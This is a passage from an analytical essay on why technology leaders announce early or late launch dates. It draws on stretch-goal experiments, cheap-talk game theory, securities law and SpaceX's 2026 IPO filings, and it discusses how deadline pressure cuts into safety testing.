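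INFORMS, the journal's publisher, therefore overstated the findings in the title of its press release, *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance* (2017). Gary and colleagues found no reliable effect on typical or average profit in either direction. Their experiments also do not contradict Locke and Latham's main finding, because neither study gave any group a vague goal for comparison. The goals were amounts of money, so applying the results to dates requires a further inference.

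### How people respond to a distant goal

Gary and colleagues attribute the wide spread to how people respond when their results fall short of their goal. Someone who is slightly behind usually tries to do the same things a little better. If the gap is too large for that, she may look for a different method. This can work very well, but untested methods often fail, and a failure widens the gap and makes her more likely to try another.

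She may also quietly give up on the assigned goal and aim for something near her current results. With no gap left between her goal and her results, she has no reason to improve. If the company is close to bankruptcy, she may stop experimenting and concentrate on survival, which can save the company but can also leave it stuck barely above failure.

Study 2 supports much of this account. Before the final round, students with stretch goals reported more willingness to take risks (6.2) than those with moderate goals (4.4). They also changed more of their five decisions by over 30% from one quarter to the next, though both groups made small adjustments equally often. On a scale from 0 to 10, commitment to the goal started at about the same level, 5.4 under stretch goals and 5.8 under moderate ones. By the final round it had fallen to 4.0 in the stretch group and risen to 6.1 in the moderate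 group. The students who had fallen furthest short of their goals were the least committed.

Musk says desperation led him to a better material for SpaceX's Starship rocket. He told Patel that the company first planned to build it from carbon fiber, but progress was so slow that he concluded they would never get to Mars at that rate. He switched to stainless steel, which costs about a fiftieth as much and is far easier to weld. By his account, the steel rocket also came out lighter because it needs less heat shielding.

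Some companies lack the resources to search this way. *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argues from theory that stretch goals most tempt the organizations least able to absorb a failure. A failing company is drawn to an apparently impossible goal because it needs a dramatic improvement, but it has no money or staff to spare if the first attempt fails. A later review by See, Miller and Sitkin, *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?*, concludes that such goals help only organizations that have both strong recent results and spare resources. About half the people they surveyed in healthcare and other industries said their employer had set a stretch goal in the past year. It seems unlikely that so many employers met both conditions.

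Who bears the risk also matters. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, Shayne Gary, the lead author of the airline study, says that aggressive targets suit a venture capital firm that needs only one in ten of its companies to pay off. If each company has a 13% chance of reaching its stretch goal, like the students in Study 2, and their chances are independent, an investor in ten companies has about a 75% chance of at least one success, while an employee's company still has only a 13% chance. An investor may therefore sensibly encourage dates that are a bad bet for the people who have to meet them.

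### Why success stories mislead

Business writers often defend stretch goals with success stories, but a single story can mislead, even about one company. UNSW BusinessThink repeats a story about Toyota, which gave its engineers a year to design a car with twice the fuel efficiency. They tried 80 hybrid technologies and produced the Prius. The same article links another Toyota stretch goal, overtaking General Motors as the world's largest carmaker, to corner-cutting and the recall of thousands of cars.

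The airline experiments show how large this distortion can be. In Study 2, the most profitable fifth of the students with stretch goals made about $953 million on average, more than six times the average for students with moderate goals. A writer who interviewed only that fifth for a book would leave out the students who had the same goal and nearly went bankrupt. The writer would hear that an impossible goal had forced the successful students to rethink the business, and might well believe it.

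The results for the other four-fifths are less certain. Gary and colleagues report that these students averaged about $120 million, less than the moderate group's $149 million. But the overall mean of $362 million implies that they averaged about $214 million, more than the moderate group. One of the published figures must be wrong or calculated differently, so we can't tell from the paper whether the less successful students would have earned more with a moderate goal.

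The same selection affects stories about tight deadlines. People remember the product that a small team finished in a seemingly impossible six months. Teams that received the same deadline and took two years have little reason to mention it, and companies that closed before finishing have nobody left to tell the story. Judging a leader's methods would require knowing every early date she set, including those for projects she later canceled.

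### The "Goals Gone Wild" dispute

Ordóñez and colleagues accept that goals motivate people, but argue that researchers have neglected the harm goals do. They compare goal setting to a prescription drug, which needs careful doses and close supervision. Some of their evidence comes from experiments on attention. In one, students proofread a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students told to correct only one kind. In another, people who were given difficult goals for both the quantity and quality of their stock choices sacrificed quality.

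This is a particular problem for dates, because few people outside the company can see how well a product works, while anyone can see whether it shipped in December. Staff under pressure to meet both a date and a quality standard will be tempted to let quality slip. One of the paper's examples is the Ford Pinto, which managers rushed to market with safety checks left undone.

Hard goals can also encourage lying. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) found in a laboratory experiment that people with unmet goals were more likely to behave unethically than people simply doing their best, whether or not money depended on the goal. The relationship was strongest among people who had fallen just short. A team that is a week from finishing when its deadline arrives has also fallen just short, and it may be able to hide the gap by calling the work done. In the late 1980s, employees of the disk-drive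 maker MiniScribe met their shipping targets by sending customers bricks instead of disk drives.

Locke and Latham (2009), in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*, rejected the criticism. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) quote their reply at length in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. By that account, Locke and Latham called the evidence largely anecdotal and said that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. They accepted the cheating experiment but asked whether it was "a typical finding". Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it was not and said that this was their point, because most experiments on goals give people no opportunity to cheat, take reckless risks or neglect work that nobody measures, and so cannot show how often goals lead people to do so.

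The critics are right about the experiments, because even a thousand studies that measure only output can't reveal the corners people cut to produce it. But their stories about companies are weaker evidence, because critics pick failures just as enthusiasts pick successes. For example, they blame part of General Motors' decline on its 2002 goal of raising its market share to 29%. Executives advertised the goal on lapel pins while the company lost money on cheap loans to car buyers. But GM already had 28.2% of the market, so this was hardly a stretch goal, and we can't tell from the story how the company would have done without it.

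The two sides disagree less about learning than their titles suggest. Ordóñez and colleagues mention an air traffic control simulation in which a performance goal got in the way of learning the task, and Locke and Latham describe the same simulation. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (2026), an expert statement for Exercise and Sports Science Australia, notes that goal-setting theory now also recommends challenging learning goals for people new to a complex task. For a team building something for the first time, a learning goal might be to find three ways of cooling a chip by March. This goal is hard and has a date, but the team can set it without already knowing how to finish the product.

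### When staff stop believing the dates

At the 2018 shareholder meeting, Musk told a story about catching the school bus with his brother Kimbal. As Fortune reports it, Kimbal would say that the bus came earlier than it did, and Musk would arrive slightly after the false time and still catch it. This is a simple motivational deadline, and it worked because Musk believed it. Once he knew that Kimbal always took off ten minutes, he could add them back and miss the bus.

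Staff can learn to discount deadlines they keep missing. Gary and colleagues model the goal people really aim for as a weighted average, C × G + (1 − C) × H, where G is the assigned goal, H is past performance, and C is commitment to the assigned goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a chief executive's staff usually take 24 months and she gives them a 13-month deadline. With the initial commitment of the study's stretch-goal group, 0.54, they would aim for about 18 months. With that group's final commitment, 0.40, they would aim for nearly 20, and might not finish by then. She would still get a more ambitious plan than if she had said 24 months, but each missed deadline moves the real target closer to the old pace.

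She could respond by naming even earlier dates. If her staff have learned to multiply everything by one and a half, she has to say 12 months to make them think of 18. When the work takes 24, they learn to multiply by two. Eventually they learn nothing from her dates except that she is in a hurry, and she has no way to tell them when a date is real, such as a legal deadline of 1 July.

Teams may also discount the same date by different amounts. If the battery team believes the December date while the software team assumes March, the batteries will sit in a warehouse for three months, and the company will have paid for overtime without getting the product any sooner.

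None of these experiments gave people a long series of false dates, so they don't show how quickly people stop believing such dates. The experiment with the airline students came closest. Their commitment fell by about a quarter after two rounds, even though nobody had deceived them. Google's guidance, reproduced in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), reduces the problem by labeling goals as "committed" or "aspirational". Staff must fully meet a committed goal and explain any shortfall, but they expect to fall short of an aspirational one. A manager who uses the labels honestly can ask for something nearly impossible and still have people believe her when she says that 1 July is fixed.

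## What do leaders gain by announcing early dates to investors, customers and rivals?

Staff who miss enough deadlines learn how far to trust their leader's dates. Investors and customers have less evidence, because they can't watch the engineers' work every week and may hear only one date from a company before deciding whether to give it money. A leader can therefore gain from announcing an early date to them long after her own engineers have stopped believing her dates.

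### What each audience can give

Investors value money more the sooner they get it. Suppose the chief executive from the earlier sections is raising money from people who want a return of 25% a year. If she persuades them that the same profits will begin 12 months sooner, those profits are worth 25% more to them today. The date matters even more if her company has enough cash for only 18 months. Investors will have to put in more money before they see any sales if the launch is 24 months away, but they may not if it is 12 months away.

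SpaceX planned to raise about $75 billion by selling shares to the public in 2026, at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Scientific American judged that the pitch to investors rested on two of the company's newer and riskier bets, a fully reusable Starship rocket and AI data centers in orbit. Neither was in commercial service, so buyers of the shares had to estimate when they would be.

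An early date can persuade customers to wait for a company's product instead of buying a rival's. Someone who needs a computer now might wait six months for a better one, but not three years. In an antitrust suit filed in 1969 and dropped in 1982, the US government accused IBM of gaining market power partly by announcing new computers before they were ready. Customers may also buy a company's current product because they expect a good successor that will run the same programs.

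In 1990 Digital Research released DR DOS 5.0, a competitor to Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system. Microsoft told the press that a better MS-DOS would come out that year, but released it in June 1991. An internal performance review, which emerged in a later antitrust suit, described an "aggressive leak" campaign meant to take the excitement out of the rival's launch. The review is good evidence of why Microsoft talked about its new version when it did, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft's staff believed they would ship it in 1990.

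Some customers pay before the product exists. Since 2016 Tesla has sold a package called Full Self-Driving, whose price included features the cars did not yet have. A buyer who expects those features next year will pay more than one who expects them in ten years, when she may own a different car.

An early date can also keep rivals out of a market. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyzes a company that announces a product while a potential competitor is deciding whether to develop the same thing. The competitor may give up if it thinks it will arrive second, so the company has a reason to make a false announcement. But neither company knows how large the market will be, and an announcement suggests that the first company thinks the market is worth entering, so a company that wants the market to itself might do better not to announce.

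A launch announced for next year attracts engineers more than one in the distant future, especially if the employer pays partly in shares. Announcing an early date can therefore help a company meet it, because better engineers may finish sooner. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that competition for skilled staff could affect the company's development and production timelines.

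Governments can offer permits, contracts and public money. Officials who expect AI to outdo people within a few years have more reason to approve data centers and power plants quickly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in late 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this alongside the construction of Stargate, a huge data center project that President Trump approved. OpenAI benefits if officials take the date seriously, whether or not Altman believes it, so we cannot judge his sincerity from the benefit.

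A company that announces an early date can lose market value if it misses it. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that missed the date they had given for a new product. Announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25% on average, which shows that investors had put some trust in the dates. To tell whether the companies lost more than they had gained, we would also need to measure how much their shares had risen when they first announced the products.

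### Reasons to name a late date

Companies sometimes gain by making people expect too little. Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings, and investors are pleased when the company beats the forecast. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that analysts tended to start the year too optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company could beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were going to sell shares after the results came out. A chief executive who expects to ship in June can similarly announce September and get credit for being early.

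A late date can also calm a regulator. If lawmakers are considering rules for driverless trucks, a manufacturer might tell them that the trucks are fifteen years away and that rules can wait. It might tell investors five years if it were sure the lawmakers would not hear.

Companies with a successful product on sale have another reason to give a later date for the next one, since customers who hear about a replacement may stop buying. The usual example is Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983 after talking about its next machine too soon, though people still dispute how much this caused the bankruptcy. Newcomers with nothing to sell do not have this problem, so they may tend to name earlier dates than established companies.

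These motives conflict, and a public date reaches every audience. A chief executive who publicly tells investors 2027 can't expect her current customers to assume 2030, so she has to decide which audience matters most at the time. An outsider who knows only that she has a motive to mislead someone cannot tell whether her date is too early or too late.

### Why listeners cannot simply subtract the exaggeration

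When listeners discount a speaker's claims because they know she exaggerates, she can exaggerate more, like a leader whose staff have begun to discount her deadlines. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much people can learn from a biased speaker when she loses nothing by speaking and nobody can check what she says. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

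Suppose a chief executive knows how near a technology is, on a scale from 0 (remote) to 1 (almost here), while investors know only that every point on the scale is equally likely. After hearing from her, they choose how much to invest, also from 0 to 1. They want the investment to equal the nearness, and she wants it to be 0.1 higher. This 0.1 is her bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one it wants.

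She cannot credibly report the exact number, because she always wants investors to believe a slightly higher one. If they believed her, she would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. Once they learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.7. Investors therefore have no stable way to interpret precise numbers from her.

But she can credibly use two vague messages, "soon" and "not soon", if investors take "soon" to mean anything from 0.3 to 1 and "not soon" to mean anything below 0.3. They invest 0.65, the middle of the range, when they hear "soon", and 0.15 when they hear "not soon". If the technology is at exactly 0.3, she wants an investment of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so she does not care which message she sends. If it is at 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she prefers "not soon". If it is at 0.5, she wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, so she prefers "soon". She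 therefore has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the technology is on.

Three messages won't work with a bias of 0.1. In this version of the model, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or the speaker at the boundary will prefer the higher message. The second and third ranges would therefore be 0.4 and 0.8 longer than the first, and those differences alone add up to more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, so she can't convey any information.

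The table shows how the most informative outcome changes with the bias. The last column compares the investors' average squared error with what it would be if they heard nothing.

| Speaker's bias | Credible messages | What the "soonest" message covers | Reduction in investors' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
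| 0.25 or more | 1 | everything | 0% |

*Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an online tutorial, also shows that a larger bias leaves fewer ranges and makes them more unequal. Precision is lost mostly at the hopeful end of the scale. When a speaker with a bias toward early dates admits that her technology is remote, investors learn fairly exactly how far along it is, but when she calls it close, the product could be anywhere from barely a third finished to almost done.

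In the model, the chief executive gains nothing on average from her bias. Investors hear "soon" seven times in ten and "not soon" the other three, and they invest 0.5 on average, which is also the average nearness. She would be better off if she could commit to telling the exact truth, because the investors' remaining errors hurt her too. To gain from exaggerating, she needs listeners who don't know how biased she is or don't allow for it. Many such listeners probably exist, particularly among first-time share buyers, but the model leaves them out.

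It also assumes that she speaks only once. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) studies product announcements by a firm with a reputation to protect. Its announcements are still cheap talk, but they can convey part of the truth about the product's quality. This would work less well for a distant date, because a chief executive who promises something in ten years may have retired by the time anyone can check the date.

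### Looking for deliberate exaggeration

Sincere forecasts also run late, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). No one can therefore infer a leader's motive from a late product alone. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish deliberately early dates from honest mistakes.

In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% launched more than three months late. They also built a model in which a company can gain by knowingly announcing a false date to keep competitors out, and reported that delays in the industry were consistent with some companies doing so. They inferred intent from the pattern of delays, without access to what the companies believed.

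The 47% alone is weak evidence of deceit. If every company had honestly announced its most likely date for a product with a median of 12 months to launch, and launch times had the same spread as in the first section's example, the companies would have announced dates a little over 9 months away and missed them by more than three months 48% of the time. Evidence of strategy can come only from details such as which companies were late and whether they faced a threat of entry.

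Rogers and Stocken looked for intent in errors in earnings forecasts by comparing managers with different incentives. Their study, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2005, covered about 600 companies from 1996 to 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They compared the forecasts with actual earnings and asked whether the errors tended to favor the managers. They also asked whether this tendency was stronger when outsiders would have trouble detecting a biased forecast, since a manager making honest mistakes has no reason to make larger ones when they are harder to detect.

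Rogers and Stocken (2002) report in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, an earlier version of the study, that the errors followed this pattern. When bias was hard to detect, companies in financial distress were more optimistic than healthy ones. Companies in concentrated industries, which have few competitors, were more pessimistic than companies in crowded ones. An established company in a concentrated industry may want its profits to look modest to deter new competitors.

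Wishful thinking could explain part of the optimism. Managers of a struggling company badly want good news, and people probably find it easiest to believe what they want when the evidence is unclear, which is also when outsiders struggle to detect bias. In Byram's paper-folding experiment, the prospect of money made people more optimistic even though they gained nothing by exaggerating. Wishful thinking is a weaker explanation for the pessimism, because few managers hope for poor results. The pessimism is therefore better evidence that some managers bias their forecasts on purpose.

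The most direct method is to ask the people involved. Martin Wachs, an American transport planner, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transit proposals. In case after case, they told him they had altered forecasts of costs and passenger numbers to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI heard similar accounts from planners in Britain. One said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

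Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) combined such admissions with statistics in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. They studied 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated, and costs were on average 28% above the estimates. They argued that honest technical errors would produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and that honest optimists would have learned from experience, yet the estimates had not improved in seventy years. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, or lying, best explained the underestimates.

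The argument about learning is less convincing than the interviews. Honest people can also fail to learn from experience, as the students with the computer assignment did. Even with honest forecasts, overruns could persist for seventy years because governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest. The interviews are stronger evidence because the planners made admissions against their own interests, and they would know the difference between falsifying a forecast and being optimistic. But the interviewers did not question a random sample, so their work can't establish how common the practice is. The projects were also roads, bridges and railways, and the figures were mostly costs. The studies are therefore evidence that people misstate forecasts to win approval, but not of how often technology executives misstate dates.

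### What US securities law allows

Missing a date is not illegal in itself, and in 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue over missed dates by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act created a safe harbor, or protection from private lawsuits, for forward-looking statements, the legal term for a company's statements about its future plans or results. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an earlier safe harbor had covered only statements in documents filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

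The law protects an executive from private investor suits over a forecast date in two ways. She can identify her statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without adequate warnings, she is still protected unless the investors prove that she actually knew it was false. In a 2010 case against Cutera, a maker of medical lasers, a federal appeals court treated these as alternatives, which means that adequate warnings protect a date even if the speaker didn't believe it. But a warning that a part "may" fail isn't meaningful if the part has already failed, because it misleads investors about the present.

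The safe harbor does not stop the SEC or criminal prosecutors from pursuing an executive for a date she knew to be false. It also does not cover initial public offerings, where a company can be liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents even if it made an honest mistake. Opinions get more protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in such a document is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that investors would need. So "we expect to launch in 2028" is safe only if the company does expect it and has not hidden, say, an engineering report that puts the launch in 2031.

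Vague optimism rarely leads to liability. If an executive says that her team is making amazing progress, judges usually call this puffery, meaning talk so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Executives therefore have an incentive to say "soon" rather than "December", even though "soon" tells investors much less.

The suits over Tesla's self-driving software depended largely on these distinctions. Shareholders sued in 2023, alleging that Tesla and Musk had exaggerated what the software could do and how soon it would drive the car unaided. In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their complaint but allowed them to amend it. She found that some of the statements concerned plans rather than present abilities, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that Tesla had knowingly misled them. Other shareholders sued in Texas in August 2025, after Tesla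 began a robotaxi service in Austin.

Car owners got further in a separate case in California. They relied on consumer law, which has no safe harbor for forecasts. They also challenged a statement about the present, Tesla's claim that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let fraud and negligence claims over this statement continue, and in August 2025 she allowed groups of California buyers to sue together, without deciding whether Tesla had deceived anyone.

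The criminal case against Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, was also more about what the company claimed to have built already than about its forecasts. Milton told investors that Nikola had a working truck. A 2018 company video seemed to show it driving along a road, but the company had let it roll down a hill. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle with the SEC. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in October 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

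If Milton had only promised a working truck by 2020, prosecutors would have had to prove what he privately expected. That is much harder than proving that a truck can't move under its own power, and it may be why executives get into less trouble over dates than over demonstrations. The lack of a conviction is therefore poor evidence that a date was sincere.

Nikola went public by merging with a listed shell company, known as a SPAC. Many companies that went public this way published ambitious forecasts for years ahead, partly because lawyers thought the safe harbor covered such mergers but not ordinary IPOs. In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that removed this protection for SPACs.

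### What SpaceX filed and what Musk said

SpaceX's IPO makes it possible to compare the dates one company gives under different legal conditions. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, analyzes a speaker with two channels, one where messages carry no direct penalty and one where misreporting does. Remarks at a conference are close to the first, though the SEC can punish outright lies there too. A prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, is much closer to the second.

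At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk called building AI data centers in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI in two or three years. In February, after SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI, he said putting AI in space was obviously the only way to scale. On March 30, SpaceX confidentially submitted a draft of its offering documents, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the part of the filing that Reuters saw in April, SpaceX was far more cautious, writing that its plans for orbital AI computing relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability".

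In the amended prospectus of June 1, alongside its warnings, SpaceX said it expected Starship to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and that it expected to begin deploying its AI satellites "as early as 2028". It also told investors that the satellites would make economic sense at large scale only with a fully reusable Starship.

SpaceX's goal was to put 100 gigawatts of computing power into orbit each year, which it calculated would mean launching about a million metric tons annually. That is about 135 times the roughly 7,400 metric tons it had launched in its history up to March 2026. It set no date for this goal and warned that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

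SpaceX sold its shares in June. By mid-July Musk was naming an earlier year, 2027, for SpaceX to begin launching data centers, as Jin (2026) reported in *SpaceX начнёт запускать дата-центры в космос уже в 2027 году* on the Russian technology site iXBT. In August, Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, pointed out that this date conflicted with the filing and warned shareholders that the gap mattered. At an investment conference in New York on November 7, Musk gave the third quarter of 2027 for the first launch and 2029 for massive scale, according to Liang (2026) in *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*.

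"As early as 2028" describes the early end of the range SpaceX thought possible, not a median forecast. It is like the date to which the chief executive in the first section gave a 10% chance. Six weeks later, Musk named an even earlier year. If both statements describe the same satellites, either SpaceX became much more confident in those six weeks or one of the statements was not its best forecast.

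The two dates may not describe the same satellites. Musk's 2027 date was for data centers with chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a company could launch a few of these as a test a year before it began deploying a constellation. SpaceX might also have sped up its plans once it had the money from the offering. The public statements alone don't settle why the dates differ, so the gap doesn't prove that Musk disbelieved the earlier one.

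The prospectus may not contain the company's true expectation either. Reuters notes that US law requires companies to list their risks, and that the list also shields them from later liability. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, an opinion article, argues that SpaceX's legal advisers probably discouraged anything that sounded like science fiction. A later date helps a lawyer who fears a lawsuit, just as an earlier one helps a chief executive who is raising money. The company's own best guess could lie between the two, or its engineers might not have agreed on a date.

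SpaceX could not rely on the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 for its IPO, and its cautionary statement about forecasts does not mention the Act. In the prospectus, SpaceX acknowledged that Musk's statements attract great attention and could move its share price in either direction. It also told buyers that it had authorized nobody to give them information beyond the prospectus and related offering documents. Someone who bought shares because of what Musk said in January would therefore have trouble arguing that the company had promised it. The bylaws also require some shareholder claims to go to arbitration, so a court may never rule on the question.

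After the offering, Musk's remarks could qualify for the safe harbor if they came with suitable warnings, so the company risked less by naming a date in November than it had in June. The two sets of statements differ most on scale. In June SpaceX said it might be impossible to determine when it would reach 100 gigawatts a year, while in November Musk gave 2029 for "massive" scale. He may have meant far less than 100 gigawatts, and unless he gives a figure for "massive", people will be able to argue in 2029 about whether he was right.

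## Does deadline pressure weaken safety engineering and testing?

When a company postpones an announced date, its shares lose value and customers complain. If the work runs late, the engineers therefore have to make up the lost weeks elsewhere in the schedule. This puts them under schedule pressure, the demand to finish by a date that leaves less time than people expect the work to need.

A date that is too early can put pressure on safety engineering and testing even if it is sincere. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on software projects, found that time pressure usually starts with an error in estimating the work. A chief executive who sincerely but wrongly expects to finish in December can put her testers under the same pressure as one who named December to frighten a rival.

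### How delays use up the testing time

Engineers can test the parts of a product as they build them, but they can't test the whole product until it exists, so the most realistic tests come last. Suppose a plan allows 50 weeks for building and 10 for testing, and building takes 56 weeks, which is only 12% late. If the launch date holds, testing shrinks from 10 weeks to 4. If building ran 20% late, about as late as the most punctual students in the planning fallacy studies, there would be no time left for testing.

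Suppose also that the finished product has 100 defects and that testers find the remaining ones at a continuous rate of 20% a week, so they find fewer as fewer are left. The number remaining after t weeks is 100 × e^(−0.2t). For the last column of the table, suppose that five of the 100 defects are dangerous and that testers are as likely to find those as any others.

| Weeks of testing | Defects left | Defects found in the final week | Chance that a dangerous defect is left |
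|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 3 | 52% |
| 8 | 20 | 4 | 68% |
| 6 | 30 | 7 | 83% |
| 4 | 45 | 10 | 95% |

A team that stops testing after four weeks ships more than three times as many defects as one that tests for ten weeks. It is still finding ten defects a week when it stops, a clear sign that many more remain, but a manager in a hurry may pay more attention to the 55 it has already fixed.

Dangerous defects are often harder to find than others, because many appear only in unusual conditions. If testers found them at 5% a week, 82% would remain after four weeks and 61% after ten. The six lost weeks would then matter less, and safety would depend more on earlier work, such as deciding what the product should do if a sensor fails. A team that is already late may skimp on that work too. Hiring more people at the last minute may not help either. Kuutila and colleagues quote the computer scientist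 Frederick Brooks, who wrote in the 1970s that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

A skipped test may not matter for months or years. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes developers who fell behind while installing software in a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

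A fixed date can also shift the burden of proof. Without one, a product normally ships when its makers have shown that it is safe. As a fixed launch date approaches, people start to assume that the launch will go ahead, and an engineer with doubts has to show that the product is unsafe. With testing cut to four weeks, there may not be enough evidence to prove the product either safe or unsafe, and it then ships because the burden of proof is on the engineer.

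### Deadlines that everyone expects to miss

Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, argues that very tight deadlines can stop developers from taking shortcuts. In his model, developers care about quality but also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, and it hurts them more when missed deadlines are unusual.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A shortcut costs a developer 3 points, because she dislikes doing bad work. Missing a deadline costs her 10 points if all her colleagues meet theirs, 5 if half of them do, and nothing if none do. Managers can then choose among three policies:

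- With a generous deadline, nine developers in ten finish honestly. Being late would cost the tenth 9 points, so she takes the shortcut. Adding slack has made shortcuts rarer without ending them.
- With a tighter deadline, half finish honestly. Being late would cost the others 5 points, so they all take shortcuts.
- With an extremely tight deadline, two in ten finish honestly. Being late costs the others only 2 points, so they do the work properly and finish late.

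The worst deadline in this example is one that people can nearly meet. Similarly, people in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues were most likely to cheat when they had narrowly missed a goal. But the third policy could break down if most of the developers began taking shortcuts, because nearly everyone would then meet the deadline and anyone who missed it would stand out again.

Austin recommends planning around a realistic estimate with slack while giving developers a much earlier deadline. His conclusion comes from game theory, not from observing developers, and it depends on managers actually forgiving people who are late. The approach doesn't work for launch dates announced to customers and investors, because they won't treat a missed launch as normal. A deadline that nobody expects to meet may also soon stop motivating people, as the airline students' falling commitment suggested.

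### How firefighting displaces prevention

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study organizations at MIT, look at longer-term effects in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). When a team falls behind, it can work harder, or it can improve its process by maintaining equipment, training people and removing the causes of defects. Improvement takes time away from the current job and its benefits come later, so people under pressure drop it first.

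Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 30 on the product and 10 on prevention of this kind. If its manager moves those 10 hours to the product, output rises by a third at once. But without prevention, each hour becomes 5% less productive every month as tools break and old defects come back. After six months the team produces less each week than it did before the change, and after about a year it has produced less in total than it would have without the change.

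A manager who skips prevention work to meet a deadline nine months away has made the right choice for that deadline, but the next product will suffer. After a year without prevention, the team is only 54% as productive as before, so the next schedule is even tighter and leaves even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle a capability trap. Staff spend their days firefighting, or repairing urgent problems that earlier work could have prevented.

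Managers also misread the effects of deadline pressure. When they press a team and output rises within days, they conclude that people had been slacking. When output falls months later, they don't connect the fall with the pressure, and they apply more. Repenning and Sterman drew this account from case studies of companies' improvement programs. It explains how a series of early deadlines could do more harm than any one of them, but case studies can't show how common this pattern is among companies.

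### Studies of software projects

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure were more productive but did worse work, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The productivity finding conflicts with most models of software projects, which assume that compressing a schedule raises the total hours needed.

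The effects of deadline pressure vary with the person and the task. Kuutila and colleagues found that knowledge affects how people respond to pressure, and they mention a study in which accounting professionals did better under time pressure while students did worse. Tight deadlines seemed to do the most harm on algorithmic tasks. A deadline may therefore do less damage when an experienced team is repeating a familiar job than when people are building something for the first time. Most of the dates in this area are for work of the second kind.

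A popular claim is that moderate pressure speeds work up and severe pressure slows it down. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) reported this pattern in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*. As pressure rose, projects took less time and effort at first, then more. They found no significant effect on quality.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, then separated budget pressure from schedule pressure, using projects at a large technology company. They found the U-shape for budget pressure but, contrary to their prediction, no significant curve for schedule pressure. They suggested that client involvement might have reduced the benefits. So the best-known evidence for a helpful amount of pressure concerns tight budgets more than early dates. Mountain Goat Software, a training company, cites this research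 as showing that cutting a team's estimate by up to 20% shortens delivery, but that does not justify taking 20% off every date.

These studies also measure quality mostly by ordinary defects, and a program with twice as many defects may be annoying without being dangerous. Research on safety has to look at people who get hurt.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

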